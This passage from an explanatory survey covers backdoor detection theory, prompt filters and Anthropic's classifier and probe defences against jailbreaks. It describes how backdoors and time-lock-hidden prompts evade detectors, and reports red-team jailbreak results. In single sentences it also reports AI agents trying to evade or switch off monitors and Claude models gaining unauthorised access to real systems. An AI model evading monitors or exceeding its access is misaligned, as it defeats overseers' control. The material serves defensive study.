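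The second result covers every efficient test, including spectral signatures, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. Developers normally train all the layers, and the researchers left open whether the backdoor would survive that training.

These backdoors also limit what tests can show about a model's resistance to adversarial examples. A backdoored model can be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one even though every input has a nearby adversarial version.

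However, these theorems concern examining a model in advance. An input detector has an easier task because the attacker must submit the trigger to use the backdoor. The backdoor in the first result relies on digital signatures, which are very hard to forge but easy to check. An operator who could read the model's weights might therefore be able to recognise a trigger when it arrived, even without being able to produce one.

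Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't require detecting malicious inputs. The operator adds random noise to copies of the input and averages the model's answers, so that a small change to the input can't alter the result much. This works only if the operator knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

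In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models in the game answer yes or no.

1. The attacker chooses a source of ordinary inputs and an honest model f.
2. Chance picks one input from that source, x\*, to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a tampered model f\* that gives a different answer from f on x\* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
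4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the tampered model with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the model and run it on further ordinary inputs. The trigger is chosen at random, although real attackers choose their own. If the attacker could choose the trigger and both models, each model could look like a tampered version of the other, and the defender could do no better than guess.

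With unlimited time, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the models the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs that such models can label in every possible way. Consider models that answer "yes" to every number above some threshold. They can give a single number either label, but they can't answer "yes" to 3 and "no" to 5, so their VC dimension is 1. Writing d for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

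max(½, 1 − c × d × ε)

where c stays between two fixed constants.

The defender wins by learning a new model from the suspect one. The defender runs the suspect model on a sample of ordinary inputs, uses the results to predict its answer on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. If the tampered model differs from the honest one on only a tiny share of inputs, most samples won't include any of those inputs, so the predictions will usually match the honest model's answers.

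Suppose the VC dimension d is 100 and the backdoor affects one ordinary input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including an affected one. With enough votes, the defender provably has at least about a 99.8% chance of winning. But the VC dimension of a neural network can exceed its number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the guarantee would be useful only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one ordinary input in a billion.

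The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the models from examples, provided ε is small enough. They also proved that when the model can be any reasonably small Boolean circuit, a very general way of describing a computation, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even with access to the complete model.

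The impossibility result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. The result is stronger because the attacker wins even when the trigger is random and not the attacker's choice.

Some defences are faster than learning. A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If the inputs are random strings of bits, about one in a million reaches any given leaf 20 questions deep. So in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs get that deep.

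Suppose the tampered tree may disagree with the honest one on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. If the trigger reached a leaf after *a* questions in the honest tree and *b* in the tampered one, at least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*) would follow both paths and get different answers. So *a* + *b* must be at least 40, and at least one of the leaves must be 20 or more questions deep. In the honest tree this is very unlikely for a randomly chosen trigger, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the tampered one. A defender who flags any input that reaches a leaf at least 20 questions deep therefore has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of at most 0.1% each.

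This test looks at how the model reached its answer, similar to Christiano's earlier proposal for mechanistic anomaly detection. But Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula, built from simple logical steps, that defeats a similar approach. On random inputs, every possible combination of values occurs at each step at least one-eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single step. The backdoor becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula. A detector that checks each neuron separately for unusual activations could have the same problem.

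### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter for a language model is usually much smaller than the model, because checking every prompt with an equally large model would be expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can't protect every model.

For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a way of writing malicious prompts for it such that the malicious prompts make the model produce harmful output, but no filter much faster than the model can distinguish them from the harmless ones. This requires time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The malicious request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not.

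Ball and colleagues also considered models that cooperate with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, no efficient filter can recognise the malicious prompts, even one slower than the model. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist. The same holds if the model has a public key that the attacker and the filter both know, assuming public-key encryption is possible.

Another theorem covers filters that check the model's answer. Some models can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This applies where harm is hard to judge, since a filter could catch answers that were easy to recognise as harmful. Ball and colleagues' example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

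Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters that have no access to the model's internals. This is a reason to study probes, which reuse the model's own computation. The theorem about fast filters doesn't apply to probes, but that doesn't guarantee that a probe will work. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues see little point in one, because the operator could then use the filter's model to answer the prompts.

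### Whether the assumptions hold

Tramèr's theorem and the VC dimension result need no unproved assumptions. The cryptographic results do.

| Impossible task | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Finding a backdoor by querying a model | One-way functions |
| Finding a backdoor by inspecting certain simple networks | Hard lattice problems or planted clique |
| Efficiently recognising triggers for all small circuits | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
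| Protecting every model with a much faster prompt filter | Time-lock puzzles |
| Filtering prompts for a model that shares a secret with the attacker | One-way functions |
| Filtering prompts for a model with a public key | Public-key encryption |

Nobody has proved these assumptions. Each row needs at least one whose proof would also show that P ≠ NP, the still unproved claim that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. In one special case, an attacker can disguise a single prompt perfectly without any such assumption, if the attacker and the model share a random secret as long as the hidden message.

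A faster algorithm for a hard problem doesn't necessarily refute the assumption behind a theorem. Suppose the best known method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and someone finds one that takes 2^√n steps. For n = 10,000, the new method still needs about 10³⁰ steps. Attackers would have to use larger keys, but the theorem would still hold. To refute the assumption that one-way functions exist, someone would need an efficient way to reverse every candidate.

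The best-known time-lock puzzle depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number. Anyone who can factor the number, as a large quantum computer could, can solve the puzzle quickly. Researchers have since built time-lock puzzles from a lattice problem that may withstand quantum computers, so the theorem about fast filters doesn't depend on factoring alone.

### Doubts about practical relevance

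The strongest reason to doubt that these limits matter in practice is that they show only that some bad models exist. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main theorem behaves in a contrived way. An ordinary language model doesn't normally solve cryptographic puzzles, and a small filter might protect it fairly well. They reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have caused real damage. In 2016, a thief exploited such a weakness in a program on the Ethereum blockchain to steal over $60 million.

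Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like the obfuscated backdoor in their result on circuits, although a trained network may be hard to understand for other reasons. A defender may also know more than their game allows, and one with access to the whole training process, including the data, might be able to find the trigger despite the obfuscation.

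Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a mathematical reply for the most familiar kind of backdoor, in which the attacker adds wrongly labelled examples to the training data. Kaneko treats training as a way of learning the trigger rule. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches the model when to misbehave, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, training can't put it into the model either.

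A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If the attacker hides the key in the weights, it can reach them only through the labels, so the same argument applies. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or design the training inputs around the secret, so the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues remain possible.

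Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. Triggers from earlier research, including writing styles, gave the same pattern, and no setting produced a backdoor that worked but was impossible to reconstruct.

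The defender in this proof has labelled examples of the trigger, which an operator who has never seen the attack won't have. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attempts to attack the model or from investigations after an incident. Existing methods that search a model for its trigger can also supply the labels, but in the experiments this required more examples as the trigger rule became more complex.

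## Combining detectors in deployed systems

A detector that misses some attacks can still make attacks harder. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the attacker needs ten attempts on average instead of one. The detector can also send doubtful inputs to a slower, more accurate judge and flag an account that makes repeated attempts.

Repeated attempts are much easier to recognise than single ones. Suppose a detector catches 30% of attacks and flags 0.05% of ordinary prompts, and the operator reviews every account with three or more flags. An attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 96% chance of triggering a review, while a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1.4% chance. These figures assume that flags are independent, which is unrealistic for some customers. For example, a virologist who asks similar questions every day may set off the same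 false alarm every day.

### Two detectors and their shared mistakes

An operator who runs two detectors can block an input if either one flags it. If each detector misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 10% × 10% = 1%. But an attack that fools one detector often fools the other too. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, then

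P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If each detector misses 10% of malicious inputs, the combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 therefore raises the combined miss rate from 1% to 5.5%. The table also shows the false alarms if each detector flags 1% of ordinary inputs, and the results of blocking an input only when both detectors flag it.

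| Correlation | Either flag blocks: attacks missed | Either flag blocks: false alarms | Both flags needed: attacks missed | Both flags needed: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 19% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

The correlation between two detectors' misses can differ from the correlation between their false alarms, because misses occur on attacks and false alarms occur on ordinary inputs. Even if the misses were weakly correlated on old attacks, an informed attacker can search for an input that gets past both detectors.

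### The cost of a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap detector checks everything and passes suspicious inputs to an expensive one. If the first costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the inputs, then

average cost per input = c₁ + e × c₂

Suppose the expensive detector costs $3 per thousand inputs and the cheap one costs $1. Checking a million inputs with the expensive detector alone costs $3,000. If the cheap detector checks every input first and sends 10% of them to the expensive one, the cascade costs $1,000 + 10% × $3,000 = $1,300. The cheap detector accounts for 77% of that, so the best way to save more is to make it cheaper. If it cost almost nothing and sent 5.5% of inputs to the expensive detector, the total would fall to about $165.

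A cascade of this kind blocks only the attacks that both stages flag. If the first stage flags 99% of attacks and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade blocks about 89%. The operator therefore gives the first stage a low threshold. The extra false alarms use some computation, but customers notice them only if the second stage also flags the input.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two generations of a combined system. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work on nearly every question in a field. They were concerned that models would help people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one is less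 dangerous.

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote prompts and answers for both kinds of subject, and the researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques. They used the results to train one classifier that reads the prompt and another that reads the answer. The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

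Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype, a test known as red-teaming. According to Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours in two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. No one obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report appeared successful only because a software fault let some text through after the classifier had triggered.

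The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These modest increases were measured on the later version, not on the prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks.

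Participants in a public challenge in February 2025 found a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams passed all eight levels. One team used the universal jailbreak, another used one that was borderline universal, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

### Judging the whole exchange

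*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Further testing had found attacks that got past the earlier system because each classifier saw only part of the exchange. However, evading the classifiers this way also made the protected model, Claude Opus 4, less capable. Two of the attacks lowered its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

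The new system uses an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first and then, as the model writes, keeps judging the answer together with the prompt. An answer that looks harmless alone may be easy to recognise as harmful when read with the prompt. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two separate classifiers, so the researchers built a cascade. Its first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, the same proportions as in the $1,300 example. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. The final system replaced the first stage with a linear probe.

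The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Relative cost | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
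| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. It refused 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the month ending on 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new design. The 0.05% includes any real attacks that were refused, so the false alarm rate is at most 0.05%.

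The evidence on robustness is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the oldest system's rate, they would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The two-stage cascade had also passed this test in the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with considerable effort and automated tools. The tests covered only the four kinds of weapon, so they don't show how well the system handles other subjects or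 prompt injections.

### Training the probe to wait

The final system's probe reads activations from every layer of the protected model as the model processes each token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion weights still needs less than 1/20,000 of the computation that a small separate classifier needs.

A probe that watches an answer as it appears has to avoid overreacting to single words. During training, the researchers therefore averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, much as Google DeepMind's preferred probe averages within windows of ten. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number:

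new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × latest score

where a is a small fraction that sets how quickly old tokens lose influence.

The training labels caused another problem, because each applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph about chemistry, after which only one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on the shared paragraph, although there is nothing wrong with it. The researchers instead weighted the training error at each token by how harmful the probe considered that point:

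weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

where z is the averaged score. If an exchange had only two scores, −2 and 3, the first would get less than 1% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the opening paragraph as harmless without much penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, as it should, because in use one such alarm ends the answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red-teaming, the probe did best with both changes and worst with neither. It missed about 1.4% of attacks when it used every layer, and a larger share when it used fewer layers. It nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless science questions.

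### Do probes and classifiers make different mistakes?

Cunningham and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the saved jailbreak attempts. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. A possible reason their errors differ is that a probe uses the protected model's activations, while a separate classifier processes the text separately from that model.

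The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks used to measure its success, so the results somewhat overstate how well the pairs work. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the choice of weights probably made little difference. The more serious limitation is that the attacks came from earlier tests, and nobody designed them to beat this pair.

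In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.25. The classifier's score can thus outweigh a mildly suspicious probe score, but a very high probe score can still determine the result. Since the probe adds almost no computation, the system needs about an eighth of the computation of the earlier cascade, as in the $165 example.

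OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues report that its first stage screens for sensitive topics instead of jailbreaks. In one of its systems, a fast classifier checks whether the content is related to biology and, if so, passes it to a classifier that uses more compute. A topic filter doesn't have to recognise the attacker's technique, but it has to escalate many harmless requests, such as ordinary homework questions. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini instead screen for harmful requests directly.

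Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Google DeepMind also combines automated tests of Gemini with attacks by specialist teams. In October 2026, OpenAI described tests of its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which AI agents tried to evade the monitors or switch them off. These monitors are meant to detect misbehaviour by the model, whether or not the input is malicious.

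### Automated attackers

Hours of human effort have become a less useful measure of robustness, because AI systems now find jailbreaks much faster than people do. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its safety targets, describes a test completed in October 2026 that compared an automated red-teaming system with the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. The test used eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers, for 24 pairs of question and classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

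Anthropic calls the system Anvil. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), people in one of the biology bounties spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions. In cybersecurity tests, Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model. Its first success in each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

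The safeguards still increased the number of messages an attack needed. Most of the cybersecurity tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was 28-fold. That many messages from one account should be easy to notice. Anvil also had some advantages over a typical outsider, including tools for probing the classifiers' scores and its own Claude model that ran without safeguards. When Anthropic switched that model's safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions.

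Fixed and adaptive attacks can give very different measures of the same improvement. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from extracting its models' hidden reasoning. As it updated the classifiers, the share of fixed attacks they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, almost an 80-fold improvement, but the number of requests Anvil needed for its adaptive attacks rose only about threefold. In real traffic, the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on one model and from 33.8% to zero on another, although Anthropic had made other changes at the same time.

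An outside test found a similar difference. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. The models resisted most attacks, including almost all that used fixed disguises. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies.

A count of jailbreaks also doesn't show how serious each one is. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) describes Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks by how easy they are to discover, how easy they are to turn into a tool, and how many kinds of request they unlock.

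### Patterns across an account

An alarm can start an investigation, as it did with one of the life-science researchers whom Anthropic cut off in 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, the company found a link to a military research institute and a relay platform that hid users' locations, neither of which was visible in the prompt. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities, so a system that counts flags by account also needs a way to recognise returning users.

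A company can restrict a suspicious account instead of banning it. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic limited some accounts to older, less capable models. This reduces both the harm from a missed attacker and the harm to a wrongly suspected customer.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic opened a test version of a monitoring service that looks for harmful projects split into many innocent-looking requests. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the service sends suspicious cases to the business customer's security team, and Anthropic receives information about the alarms but not the conversations. In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) also plans to automate investigations across users, but says it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

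Detectors can only catch malicious inputs in traffic that passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors had access to Claude through a setting that disabled both blocking and logging, so the classifiers' accuracy made no difference to the contractors' conversations.

### Are output checks and permissions better?

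Some defences don't require recognising a malicious input. An output check screens the answer for harm, however the attacker obtained it, and limits on an agent's permissions prevent certain actions regardless of what the agent has read. If these defences work well, inspecting inputs may seem unnecessary.

The case for checking a chatbot's output is strong because an attacker can disguise a question in countless ways, but the answer has to contain something the attacker can use. Sharma and colleagues relied on the answer classifier to stop many universal jailbreaks, with the prompt classifier supporting it by blocking attempts to evade it. The exchange classifier, however, is evidence for reading both the prompt and the answer, since the prompt can clarify an ambiguous answer. Checking the prompt first can also save the computation needed to generate an answer.

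Restricting an assistant's permissions is often a better first defence against prompt injections than detecting them. An assistant that only summarises web pages doesn't need to send email, and if it can't, a hidden instruction to forward someone's messages will fail even if every detector misses it. But an assistant that manages someone's inbox has to read strangers' messages and send replies. Asking the user to approve each reply would help, but it would make the assistant much less convenient. Input detection is most useful for agents like this, which can't do their job without the dangerous permission.

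Limits on permissions can fail too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for the test, so there was little else to stop them when the containment failed.

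Permissions also don't stop a chatbot from explaining something dangerous. To reduce that risk, a developer can restrict who may ask, as Anthropic does in its Cyber Verification Program. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the least restricted of the programme's three tiers is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids. A more experimental option is to restrict what the model knows. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 study of training that confines knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses to separate modules, which the operator can switch off. A jailbreak could not extract the knowledge in a switched-off module, provided the training had kept it out of the rest of the model.
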